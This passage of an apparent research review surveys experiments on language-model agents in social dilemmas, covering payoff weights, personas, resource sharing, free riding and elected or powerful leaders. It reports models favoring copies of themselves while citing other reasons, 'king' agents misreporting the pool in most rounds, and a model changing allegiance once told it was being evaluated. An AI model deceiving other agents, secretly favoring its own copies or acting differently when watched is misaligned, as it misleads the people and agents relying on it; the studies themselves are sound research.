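Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 choice tests, most of them established in behavioral economics and psychology. In a typical item, the model picks one of several ways to divide money between itself and someone else who has no say. With no instructions about what to value, all three models had an a close to 0.5 in the tests, so they seemed to value another's payoff as much as their own, but a was close to zero in all three games. The models also put much less weight on the environment in the games than in the tests. Their concern about the payoff gap was close to zero in both.

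Poor planning can't explain the difference. Abels and colleagues used the weights from the tests to predict choices in the final round of each game, where there are no future rounds to plan for. In every combination of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. The study doesn't establish why. Models may treat dividing money as a question about fairness and a game as a contest to score well in, but nobody has tested this.

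The researchers then told the models to adopt 23 personas with definite priorities. Across games and models, the weight a averaged 0.05 for agents told to care only about their own payoff and 0.93 for agents told to care only about the partner's. Finer instructions had less effect. Personas meant to give money a weight of one third gave it 0.47, and those meant to give it one half gave it 0.48. An instruction to care only about the environment produced an environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

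The weights and decision habits estimated in one game helped predict choices in the others. Without further adjustment, they usually did so at least as accurately as the assumption that an agent followed its persona perfectly. Estimates from the collective-risk dilemma predicted choices best, perhaps because that game combines a private cost of giving with a shared loss to avoid.

This is better evidence of consistency than the questionnaires provide, but these prediction tests used agents with personas. The same persona instructions were in the prompt for both games, so the consistency may come from those instructions rather than the model. For models without a persona, the evidence is only that *a* was near zero in all three games.

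### Giving a model a person's preferences

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) used instructions of this kind to make language models imitate particular people who had played the Centipede Game. In this game, two players take turns deciding whether to stop or pass. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 with each pass, and whoever stops takes three quarters of it. If nobody stops in six turns, both players get nothing in one version of the game and split the pot equally in the other.

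A selfish player who reasons backward from the end stops on the first turn. A player who cares about the partner may pass, but passing requires a larger weight w on the partner's payoff as the pot grows. If the player expects the partner to stop on the next turn, passing on the first turn lowers the player's own payoff from 30 to 20 and raises the partner's from 10 to 60, so it is worthwhile if w is above 0.2. On the fifth turn, passing lowers the player's payoff from 150 to 60 and raises the partner's from 50 to 180, so w has to be above 0.69.

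The people had also taken a standard test that measures social value orientation as an angle. In each of six questions, they chose among nine ways to divide points. The angle is

arctan[(average points to the other − 50) / (average points to self − 50)]

so someone who averages 85 points for each person scores 45°.

Without this information in their prompts, most of the eight models played far more predictably than people did, and even models from the same family played differently. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with an equal split, while GPT-5.4 reliably stopped from the third turn on. Saponara and colleagues then put one person's six answers and the resulting angle into the prompt and told the model to act accordingly. They did this for each of the 56 sets of answers in the human data. At nearly every turn, higher angles made the models less likely to stop. The average gap between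 the models' and people's probabilities of stopping fell from 46 to 28 percentage points in the version with an equal split, and from 32 to 24 points in the other.

The models' play was still often a poor match for people's. In the version that ends with nothing, an agent that flipped a coin at every turn would have matched people more closely than six of the eight models did. In the other version, GPT-5.4 Mini was the closest match, although it usually failed the comprehension test that the human players had taken. A model can apparently connect "prosocial" with "pass" without understanding the game well.

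The same six questions measured the models' own preferences poorly. GPT-5.4 looked self-interested when it answered for itself and prosocial when the prompt asked it to predict a participant's answers. Listing the options in reverse order lowered the average angle, and a model's angle did not predict how it played. These findings agree with the results from the 15 tests, but the two studies share authors, so they are not fully independent.

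### Giving up work for another agent

The games above award points that a model has no obvious use for. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) instead had agents give up part of their assigned work. They define welfare regard as concern for how an agent's choices affect others, for those others' own sake and not because those others are useful. They measure only behavior consistent with it, because they can't observe the motive.

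In the main resource-sharing experiment, two agents use a computing cluster reserved for a fixed time. One agent has already queued six jobs of about 18 minutes each, which fill all the available time. The other has six jobs of about 3 minutes each and can't finish any of them unless the first agent gives up some of that time. The prompt tells the agents to act as the situation calls for and doesn't mention sharing or competing.

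Dropping one long job frees roughly enough time for all six short ones. If every job counts the same, an agent whose w is above one sixth should drop a job. The five models dropped 16 to 34 percent of their jobs on average, or about one to two jobs. Grok 4.3 dropped the most, but this doesn't necessarily show that it gave the most weight to the other agent's payoff, because dropping a second job would often have freed more time than the other agent needed.

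Cassel and colleagues ran two variants with similar trade-offs. In one, an agent holds all the software-testing capacity and can give up two of its own six batches to let the other agent run all twelve of its batches. In the other, an agent holds a department's whole purchasing budget and can give up one item to pay for all eight items on the other agent's list.

| Model | Cluster: share of own jobs given up (%) | Testing: sessions in which it gave (%) | Purchasing: sessions in which it gave (%) |
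|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.7 | 36 | 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.0 | 95 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.4 | 86 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 33.9 | 88 | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.5 | 98 | 4 |

Giving produces a larger gain in purchasing (eight items for each one lost) than in testing (six batches for each one lost). An agent that puts a fixed weight w on others' payoffs, and counts items and batches alike, would therefore give at least as readily in purchasing as in testing. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 instead gave almost always in testing and almost never in purchasing.

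The instructions probably explain much of this. In the purchasing task, the agent was instructed to complete its assigned purchases "end to end" and warned that any money it transferred would not be available for its own list. In the testing task, it was instructed only to do what the situation called for. A model that keeps its budget may be following its instructions rather than favoring itself. In a real deployment, the operator loses out when an agent gives up its work.

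Cassel and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to review conversations in which one agent was abusing another. They told it how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it stepped in, and varied that number. In three of the six conversations, it always stepped in when the number was below three, and did so less often as the number rose toward 200. The number made no difference in the other three.

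### Favoring one's own family

Claude Opus 4.8 gave more often to copies of itself. In the testing task, it gave to the other agent in 75 percent of sessions when that agent was also Opus and in 26 percent when it was one of the other four models. To test whether the other agent's name or its behavior was responsible, Cassel and colleagues changed the agent's label in the purchasing task. Opus gave to agents labeled Claude Opus 4.8 in 55 percent of sessions and to agents labeled GPT-5.5 in 21 percent. The model actually behind the label made almost no difference (37 and 39 percent).

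Opus rarely gave the name as its reason. It usually said that giving to an agent labeled Claude was efficient, and that it refused other agents to focus on its own task, although the trade was the same. Not every model has this bias. Averaged over all five models, agents gave to the same model only slightly more often than to others in the testing and purchasing tasks, and less often on the cluster.

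Opus may favor a copy of itself for reasons other than caring about it. One summary of its reasoning described both parties as "effectively me", which makes the gift closer to moving money between one's own accounts. Opus might also expect a copy to use the resources well.

### Cooperating because the other agent will do the same

Suppose a selfish player in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 believes that if it switches from defecting to cooperating, its partner will make the same switch with probability b. Switching lowers the player's payoff by 1, but the partner's switch would add 3, so the player cooperates if 3b is greater than 1, which means b must be above one third. For a player who treats the partner's choice as independent, the threshold for w, the weight it gives to the partner's payoff, is also one third. In the four-player public goods game, both thresholds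 are one half. In these games, a selfish agent that expects others to switch with it therefore behaves identically to an agent that cares about others if b equals w, and changing the size of the payoffs cannot distinguish them.

Decision theorists have long disputed whether this reasoning is sound. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose. According to causal decision theory, it should consider only what its choice causes, so an agent that can't influence its partner should defect even against an exact copy.

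In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. When similarity wasn't mentioned, all but GPT-4o defected almost every time, as in *CoopEval*. When given a score, six of the nine never cooperated at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent and never at 100 percent.

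The models' written reasoning suggests that concern for others played little part in their choices. Kundu and colleagues had another model check this reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximizing one's own payoff was common throughout, while raising the total payoff rarely came up. The argument that similar agents will choose alike became more common as the score rose. These findings fit the models' behavior, although written reasoning can leave out what drives a choice.

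Some models responded to the word "similarity" more than to any evidence of it. When the prompt said that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more at higher scores. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored such scores, though they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. Gemini, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated when told that a score existed but wasn't available. Describing the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity lowered cooperation in some models. Similarity had a weaker effect in games with more than two players.

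### When payoffs conflict with a moral norm

A prompt can also give an agent a reason to cooperate that is unrelated to the other player's payoff. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) built a test called MoralSim from a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a repeated two-player public goods game. One version is morally neutral. In the others, defecting means misreporting earnings to a business partner despite a contract, violating users' privacy, or harming the environment. The opponent always cooperates or always defects, and the prompts don't give the agent a goal.

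All nine models cooperated more in the moral versions, but the size of the increase varied widely. GPT-4o went from 20 to 68 percent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 34 to 56 percent, and Qwen-3-235B from 0 to 8 percent. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. For most models, cooperation was highest in the contract version, where only the business partner is harmed, and lowest in the privacy version, where the victims are users outside the game. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship between the players matters, since the players are partners in the contract version and competitors in the other two. Every model also cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game early.

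A stable preference can lead an agent to act differently in situations with the same payoffs. For example, an agent that values honesty should treat breaking a contract differently from choosing an unlabeled option that pays the same. Rewording the prompt without changing the situation is a better test of whether preferences are stable. When Backmann and colleagues paraphrased the prompts for two models in two of their set-ups, cooperation changed by an average of only 1.8 percentage points.

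Other changes of wording have had large effects. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, described the same vote to 82 models in two ways. People who choose A always survive, and people who choose B survive only if about half or more of all people choose B. When the prompt began by stating that choosing A guarantees survival, the models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials. They chose B in 68.8 percent when the prompt stated that everyone survives if a majority chooses B and left the models to infer that A was safe.

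Wang and Zhang describe B as the cooperative choice, but everyone also survives if everyone chooses A, so the vote is not a social dilemma as defined here. The prompt told the models to reply with only a single letter, so they may have missed that A was safe. The result is strong evidence that wording can change a model's choices, but weak evidence that it changes the weight a model gives to others' payoffs.

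*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) examines two social dilemmas in which the prompt included a pre-filled choice. Models were more likely to keep this default when it was worded as an instruction than when it was worded as permission, and the wording mattered more than which model was playing. A model labeled "cooperative" on the basis of one prompt may therefore have cooperated because of how that prompt was worded.

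### Telling a preference from a response to framing

Perrault and Wilder propose varying one possible reason for cooperating at a time. They tried this on GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a simulated economy where agents earn credits for tasks and shut down if they can't pay for their upkeep. Each model chose between packages that paid different amounts to itself and to another model.

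Telling a model that future partners will see its choices makes generosity more useful to it without changing anything about the current partner. Sol and GLM became more generous in this condition, so reputation was part of their motive. Fable, which already valued most partners' credits as highly as its own, hardly changed. It also nearly always accepted less attractive tasks so that its partner could have better ones, which is harder to explain by self-interest because a more pleasant task does little for anyone but the partner.

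The researchers also changed how the prompt described the partner without changing the value of cooperating with it. One prompt called the partner a "continuation" of the model and another called it a "fork", and both said that it shared the model's entire context. Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork. Perrault and Wilder infer that Sol cares about agents it regards as close to itself. But their evidence is Sol's response to a single word, which could also reflect sensitivity to framing.

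Even Fable's generosity depended on its prompt. When told that the game was an evaluation that would be repeated many times and scored by a model's average credits, Fable began to favor its own copies over other models. Perrault and Wilder expect current models' behavior to vary with context, and intend their methods mainly for future models with more stable dispositions.

If an agent gives others' payoffs a stable weight, w, its choices in one game should predict its choices in others, which can be tested. An agent whose choices in a public goods game imply a w of 0.5 should cooperate with a stranger in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, even if nobody will ever find out. In the Centipede Game, if it knows that its partner will stop at the next opportunity, it should pass on the first and second turns, where the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.43, and stop on the third, where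 the threshold is 0.56. These switching points should change with the payoffs but not with the wording. Abels and colleagues varied the payoffs widely but described each game in only one way, while Wang and Zhang varied the wording but used only one set of payoffs. Estimating w separately under several wordings of the same games would combine the two approaches.

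## What do these games show about how groups decide?

Agents that each give some weight to others' payoffs can still fail as a group, because each also reacts to what the others do. OpenSocialJax lets researchers follow this over repeated attempts. Guo and colleagues put five copies of one language model into their version of either Clean Up, where apples grow only if agents clean a river, or Commons Harvest, where picked apples regrow only near other apples. They tested eight models this way, from the small Qwen3.5-4B to GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

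Each team played five trials of up to 400 steps with the same map and hidden rules. The agents could not talk to each other, and each was told in its prompt that only its own points counted. From one trial to the next, each agent kept a record of the rules it had discovered and a short list of lessons it had written. Each model was tested on only three sets of hidden rules per world, so small differences between models mean little.

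### How the cleaning fell to fewer agents

In the river world, agents first had to find out how to clean. A tool works only if the agent picks up the right two parts in the right order, and agents have to lighten dark waste twice before another tool can clear it. Most teams needed 60 to 70 steps to clear their first patch of waste in the first trial, but only 10 to 25 in later ones. Almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first, though for several the gain then faded.

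To measure how widely a team shared the work, Guo and colleagues calculated an effective number of cleaners. They squared each agent's share of the waste cleared, added the squares and divided 1 by the sum. The result is 5 if five agents clear equal amounts and 1 if one agent clears everything. Shares of 40, 40 and 20 percent give 1/0.36, or about 2.8. For nearly every model, this number fell from trial to trial.

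A falling number can mean either free riding or a sensible division of work, so the researchers also looked at the total amount cleared. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept clearing a lot, and their returns stayed steady or rose. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleared and earned less in later trials, which looks like free riding.

The effective number probably understates how many agents did the work, because it counts the waste an agent clears but not the waste an agent lightens. In one GPT-6-Sol trial, an agent saw one teammate lighten four dark cells, another lighten eleven medium cells and a third clear twelve light cells. All three did necessary work, but the measure would count only the third as a cleaner.

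The agents' notes help explain the free riding. After the second trial, a GPT-6-Luna agent wrote that it had eaten 39 apples without entering the river. A teammate had cleared 49 cells in the same trial and eaten nothing. An agent on this team also recorded the lesson "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting".

A GPT-6-Sol agent recorded 12 apples in its first trial and 44 in its second, when it cleared no waste. It attributed the increase to harvesting while others cleaned. But its teammates had cleaned with different skill in the two trials, so comparing the trials couldn't show what would happen if the agent helped or if the others stopped. An agent that sees only its own score easily learns that harvesting raises it, and if most of its teammates learn the same thing, the river fills with waste.

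### Why every team emptied the orchard

The main measure in the orchard world was orchard lifetime, the step at which an agent eats the last apple, after which nothing can regrow. No team kept the orchard alive for all 400 steps. Seven of the models emptied it early in every trial and didn't improve with experience.

Teams of Opus agents lasted much longer. One agent saw a patch die after agents ate it bare in the first trial, and resolved to "never take the last 3 of a patch". Orchard lifetime peaked in the second trial and then fell. From the third trial on, almost all the Opus agents concluded that holding back wasn't worthwhile because others would strip the patches anyway. The others were copies of the same model, and many had also started out intending to hold back. Agents that expected less restraint from their teammates ate faster, which gave those teammates a reason to expect less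 restraint too.

Opus agents averaged 13.5 points per trial, and agents of the other seven models averaged 8.9. Most of this difference came from when Opus picked its apples, rather than from keeping the orchard alive. An apple's value depends on how ripe it is, and Opus took 72 percent of its apples at their most valuable stage, compared with 35 to 52 percent for the other models. Each apple Opus ate was worth about 29 percent more on average. Dividing points by average points per apple shows that Opus agents also ate about 17 percent more apples, roughly 16 each compared with 14. Knowledge of the rules doesn't explain the gap, since GPT-6-Sol had learned slightly more of the payoffs than Opus had.

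Opus also divided its returns unusually evenly, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference between two members' payoffs divided by twice the average payoff. The coefficient is 0 if everyone earns the same and 0.8 if one agent in a group of five earns everything. It is 0.13 in the four-player public goods game where three players end with 24 tokens each and a free rider ends with 44.

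### One cooperator among four other models

Guo and colleagues then formed mixed teams with one agent each from Opus, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GPT-6-Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash. In the river world, Opus did a growing share of the cleaning while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. The mixed teams collected more apples than teams of any single model except Opus. But Opus earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

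In the orchard, Opus still waited for apples to reach their best stage, but it stopped leaving any unpicked to help other apples regrow. Its return dropped to the level of the other models, and the orchard died as early as it did in those models' own teams. Opus wrote in one note that "Apples held back mostly go to others". In another, it wrote that it had hit the worst offender with a beam that sends an agent back to the start, which didn't stop that agent.

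The two worlds differ in what the other agents can undo. Waste that one agent clears stays cleared however many apples the others eat. New waste appears, but free riders don't make it appear faster, so one agent that keeps up with the new waste can keep apples growing for everyone.

When one agent in Commons Harvest leaves an apple unpicked, it mostly benefits agents that show no restraint, because any of the four others can take the apple. In SocialJax's version of the game, an apple took an average of 40 steps to regrow even with three other apples nearby. If each of the four other agents had just a 1 percent chance of taking the unpicked apple in any step, the chance that it would still be there after 40 steps would be 0.99 to the power of 160, or 20 percent.

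The payoffs for a lone cooperator also differ between the two games. In the Schelling diagrams described earlier, an agent among defectors earns more by cooperating in the river world, but less in the orchard. So Opus may have been following its own interest both when it kept cleaning and when it stopped saving apples. In the river world, it earned much less than it did among its own copies, but it might have earned even less if it had stopped cleaning. The diagrams are based on GPT-6-Luna's play, so they don't establish what Opus would have earned.

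Guo and colleagues' conclusion that a single cooperative agent can sustain the public good is a little too strong. In one trial, Opus's notes describe three of the other four agents lightening waste, and one of them also clearing it. A better test would surround Opus with agents that never clean.

### Planting cooperators in a group

If one cooperator can sometimes get a group to cooperate, a designer might add one on purpose. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a public goods game with ten players and a multiplier of 3, so m was 0.3. Zero, one or two of the players were programs that always contributed everything, and the rest were copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. The game lasted ten rounds, and players could use their earnings from one round to contribute in the next.

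In the statistical model, contributions in groups without a planted cooperator fell by about 3 percentage points per round. One planted cooperator almost exactly offset this decline, and two turned it into a slow rise. Showing players what each of the others had contributed, instead of just the average, helped about as much as one planted cooperator.

The effect didn't last after agents left their groups. The researchers next had each agent play a single round with nine strangers, keeping only a summary of its beliefs. On average, agents from groups with planted cooperators gave no more than the others. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception, giving about two more tokens out of ten if it had played with two planted cooperators and visible contributions. Hu and colleagues infer that the agents had gone along with their groups without adopting a norm of cooperation.

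However, the incentives changed between the two parts of the experiment. A contribution makes the other players richer, and because wealth carries over between rounds, they then contribute more. Suppose the other nine always contribute 55 percent of what they hold, about the level at which the games began. With three rounds left, counting the current one, a contributed token returns 0.30 to its giver immediately, 0.45 in the next round and 0.86 in the last. The total is 1.61, so even a selfish player should contribute. Under this assumption, a selfish player should contribute in each of the first eight rounds. In the single round with strangers, a contributed token returns only 0.30 to its giver. Given these payoffs, contributions should drop there whether or not the agents had learned to care about the others.

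### Electing a leader

Much of the research on how groups of language models manage a shared resource builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its agents, which all have equal rights, repeatedly decide how much to take from a fishery or pasture, or how much to pollute, and then discuss it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, and that most failures came from poor reasoning about the long-term effects of taking too much.

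Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. Eight agents share a stock of up to 100 units for six cycles. After each harvest, the remaining stock is multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3. At the average factor of 2, a full stock recovers fully if the group takes no more than 50 units per cycle, or 6.25 per agent.

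In the groups with elections, four of the eight agents are candidates, and each has a persona based on a range of social value orientations. Altruistic candidates care mostly about others, prosocial ones about both, individualistic ones mainly about themselves, and competitive ones want to do better than the rest. Each candidate proposes a harvesting policy and the other four agents vote. The winner also sees what everyone took and reports on it before the group's discussion. With GPT-4o and prompts that asked for honesty, the results were:

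| Leader | Total harvest | Cycles survived, of 6 | Equality (1 = even split) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 0.90 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |

Across all their experiments, Faulkner and colleagues report that groups with elections harvested 55 percent more than groups without a leader and 17 percent more than groups with a fixed leader. The 17 percent figure averages over all four kinds of fixed leader, including the competitive one that ruined its group almost immediately. In the table, a fixed prosocial leader did better than elections. Elections have the advantage of usually keeping bad leaders out, because voters strongly preferred prosocial and altruistic candidates and often gave competitive ones no votes.

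The comparison with leaderless groups is harder to interpret because the groups differ in several ways. In a group with elections, half of the agents have personas, some of which include instructions to care about others, and the group also gets a plan and a report on the harvest. The clearest evidence of a leader's influence comes from the group with a fixed prosocial leader and seven ordinary agents. Its stock lasted three times as long, which the leader's own small catch can't explain, so the others must have taken less too.

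Leaders who cared more about others did not always serve their group better. In groups of twenty GPT-4.1 agents, each agent could sustainably harvest 2.5 units, but altruistic candidates took less than 1. A group whose candidates leaned altruistic harvested 117 units in total, leaving fish in the lake that it could safely have caught, while a group whose candidates leaned competitive harvested 207 and survived all six cycles. Allowing deception in the prompts also reduced survival from 3.9 cycles to 1.8 among GPT-4o groups whose candidates leaned competitive.

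Faulkner and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation of a Mars colony in which less altruistic leaders were more effective, possibly because they put more pressure on others to contribute. So how altruistic a leader should be may depend on whether the group needs someone to set an example of restraint or someone to enforce the rules.

### Giving one agent more power

Borah gave one agent power that the others couldn't vote away. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, an agent can take up to $30, in steps of $3. The money left in the pool then doubles, up to a limit of $120, but if less than $12 is left the game ends. An agent's payoff for the round is

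amount taken / 3 + amount left in the pool / 4

Taking another $3 therefore adds 1 to an agent's payoff and reduces its share of the pool by 0.75, for a net gain of 0.25. Each of the other three agents loses 0.75. In a one-round game, an agent would hold back if it valued each other agent's payoff more than one ninth as much as its own.

Borah compared this game with three versions in which one agent has more power. The table averages the results of six models, with five runs of each version per model:

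| Version | Runs that lasted 12 rounds (%) | Total payoff of the group |
|---|---|---|
| All four choose at the same time | 90 | 912 |
| A "boss" sees the others' choices and chooses last | 47 | 625 |
| A "king" chooses last and can take everything left | 23 | 308 |
| A king also announces the size of the pool, truthfully or not | 13 | 260 |

The last kind of king gave a false figure in 94 percent of rounds. Most models understated the pool, which encourages the others to take less. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made no real difference in the two models Borah tested, so the wording probably didn't cause the collapse.

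Greed alone doesn't explain it either. Suppose the other three leave $60 in the pool each round. A king who takes all of it gets 20 and ends the game, while one who takes nothing gets 15 and the pool refills. A king who waits until the twelfth round to take everything earns 11 × 15 + 20 = 185. A selfish king who planned ahead would therefore wait, unless it expected the others to empty the pool. The GPT-4o and o3 kings did roughly this in the runs that lasted to the end, taking little at first and a large share in the final round.

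GPT-4o-mini's king instead took almost everything in the first round of every run, leaving the group with a total payoff of 42. Yet in separate tests, GPT-4o-mini always chose a sustainable amount to take, and all six models nearly always preferred a sustainable plan to an immediate grab. As with the questionnaires discussed earlier, correct answers about a situation poorly predicted how well a model would act in it.

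### Do these groups behave like groups of people?

Borah's game copies a 2011 experiment by the economists James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, so we can compare the models with people. The 19 human kings took $18.16 on average. In the first round of the simulation, GPT-4o's kings took $17.40, o3's took $12.60 and GPT-4o-mini's took $72.60. Borah describes GPT-4o as the closest to humans.

But the people played only one round, so a human king who left money in the pool gave up some of their own payoff. GPT-4o's king could expect to earn more in later rounds by holding back. Although the two averages are nearly the same, the human kings' restraint suggests some concern for others, while GPT-4o's could be pure self-interest.

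The climate game in *InvestESG* (2024) poses a similar problem. Companies can spend capital to reduce a climate risk that threatens all of them, and investors decide which companies to fund. If investors care only about financial returns, a company earns more by not spending, however many others spend. The dilemma can disappear if enough investors care strongly about sustainability, because spending then attracts capital.

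*Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas* (2026) compares several kinds of player in a shorter version with three companies and ten decade-long steps. Learning programs that pursued their own profit spent little. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini spent far more, even more than a "social planner", a learning program that controlled all the capital and maximized total profit. Giving the models a table of costs and benefits reduced their spending, as did removing all mention of the climate, but neither brought it down to the planner's level. The models' excess spending seems to come partly from trouble working with the numbers and partly from associations with climate.

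People's choices were closer to those of the language models than to those of the profit-driven programs. However, the human evidence comes from a single game with three participants, in which the investors replayed decisions that language models had made earlier. That is too little to establish how people typically play, let alone that they overspend for the same reasons as the language models. Letting the language models talk also sometimes led companies to coordinate on spending less, which a designer might not expect.

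The method of simulation can affect the results as much as the situation being simulated. In *LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems*, Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2026) compared agents with hand-written rules, language-model agents, and a game-theoretic model built with a language model's help. The three produced very different collective behavior. A researcher who used only one could easily mistake its peculiarities for facts about human groups.

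A simulation is more informative if researchers make the same change to a simulated group and a human one and compare how they respond. Hughes and colleagues did this with the 120 people who played Clean Up in groups of five. Each group played seven episodes in which players had different colors and could see how much everyone had recently cleaned. In seven other episodes, a player's teammates all looked alike, and players could see only how much they themselves had cleaned.

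The researchers ran the same comparison on learning programs with an added concern for reputation. These programs lost about 2.7 points of reward for each unit by which their recent cleaning fell short of the group's average, and about 0.18 for each unit above it. In the anonymous condition, they received unreliable information about who had cleaned. The group averages per episode were:

| | Points, identifiable | Points, anonymous | Cleaning steps, identifiable | Cleaning steps, anonymous |
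|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,227 | 982 | 396 | 337 |
| Learning programs | 604 | 339 | 422 | 299 |

When players were identifiable, both kinds of group cleaned more, earned more, took turns at the river more often, and divided it into territories less. The simulation therefore shows that a concern for reputation is enough to produce this pattern. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show reputation caused the pattern in people. Players can also use the display of everyone's cleaning to see when it is their turn, and distinct colors make it easier to fine a particular free rider.

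The effect was also larger for the learning programs, which earned 78 percent more when identifiable than when anonymous, while people earned 25 percent more. Anonymous people still cleaned 85 percent as much as identifiable ones, although Hughes and colleagues write that anonymity destroys cooperation.

The human groups' earnings also did not change significantly between the first and last episodes of either condition. In OpenSocialJax, the agents could identify each other by letter and keep notes on who cleaned, but cleaning still declined within five trials in several teams. These agents had no display of everyone's contributions and could not fine free riders, so the contrast with the human groups may be due as much to the rules as to the players. Giving language models the same display and fines would help separate these two explanations.

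## When a group does badly, are the incentives to blame?

A poor group result does not prove that the payoffs conflict. The agents that stopped cleaning in OpenSocialJax gained by leaving the work to others, but a lazy agent under a team reward loses along with its team. Fines can fix free-riding but may not help with this kind of laziness. A group can also fail because its agents lack information, because they can't settle who does what, or because nobody takes responsibility for the overall result.

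To find out which cause is at work, an experimenter can change one thing and hold the rest fixed:

| Possible cause | Change this | Keep this the same |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting payoffs | Give every agent the group's total as its goal | Facts, messages and roles |
| Missing information | Give every agent all the facts | Goals and roles |
| Failure to coordinate | Hand out a plan or different roles, with no penalty for ignoring them | Payoffs and facts about the task |
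| Nobody taking responsibility | Name one agent to check and fix the whole result | Goals, facts and tools |

The last two tests overlap, since an agent in charge will usually also make a plan.

### Failing when help is free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, some models withheld information even though payoffs did not conflict and they would have lost nothing by sending it. In groups of ten copies, on tasks that each needed four pieces of information, OpenAI's o3 completed 17 percent as many tasks as a simple program that always asks, sends and submits. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 percent as many.

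The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from incompetence. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95 percent, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When a program made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it stayed at 15 percent. The second test is harder to interpret for o3-mini, which fell from 50 to 17 percent even though it answered 95 percent of requests in the ordinary game. The program asks for every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini may have struggled with so many requests.

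A small bonus for each piece of information sent helped the models that had been withholding information, even though the payoffs did not conflict. A bonus that works is therefore weak evidence of conflicting payoffs.

The standard test for missing information comes from social psychology. Suppose three people choose between two job candidates. All three know the same two points in favor of the first candidate, and each knows a different point in favor of the second. Each person sees a score of two to one for the first candidate, but the full score is three to two for the second. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses such tasks and compares them with a version in which every agent starts with all the facts. A group that chooses well only in that version is failing to pool its facts.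 Human groups have this problem too, and a 2012 meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that they talk much more about facts everyone knows than about facts only one member knows.

### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

Real work often mixes all four causes. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied 77 scenarios in which several people's requests compete for one resource. In some runs, one agent served all the users, while in others each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. The scenarios cover four settings: researchers who share a budget of AI tokens, programmers who need their changes tested and merged before a deadline, patients who call a fully booked clinic, and friends or colleagues who share a food order or a trip. The MAMUBench benchmark consists of all the scenarios except the three about programming.

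The single agent did better in every setting. These are the averages for two of the five models, in percent:

| Setting and measure | Opus 5, single agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, single agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget: value of finished jobs, compared with the optimum | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging: value of merged changes, compared with the best plan | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
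| Clinic: urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |
| Shared orders: one user's special request honored | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

In one token-budget scenario, Nadia needs 72 million tokens for evidence that executives will review on Monday. Viktor needs 54 million for a paper, Omar 72 million for routine checks, and Rosa 90 million for an experiment that can wait until Friday. The budget is 100 million, and all the jobs start automatically. If no agent steps in, the jobs use up the budget in a little over five hours. Most are only about a third done by then, and almost nothing finishes. If the agents stop Omar's and Rosa's jobs and half of Viktor's, the budget covers all of Nadia's and the rest of Viktor's.

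Many agents never stepped in. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. The number of active agents per team therefore stayed small, going from about 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet 5 and from about 3.3 to 4 for GPT-5.6-sol.

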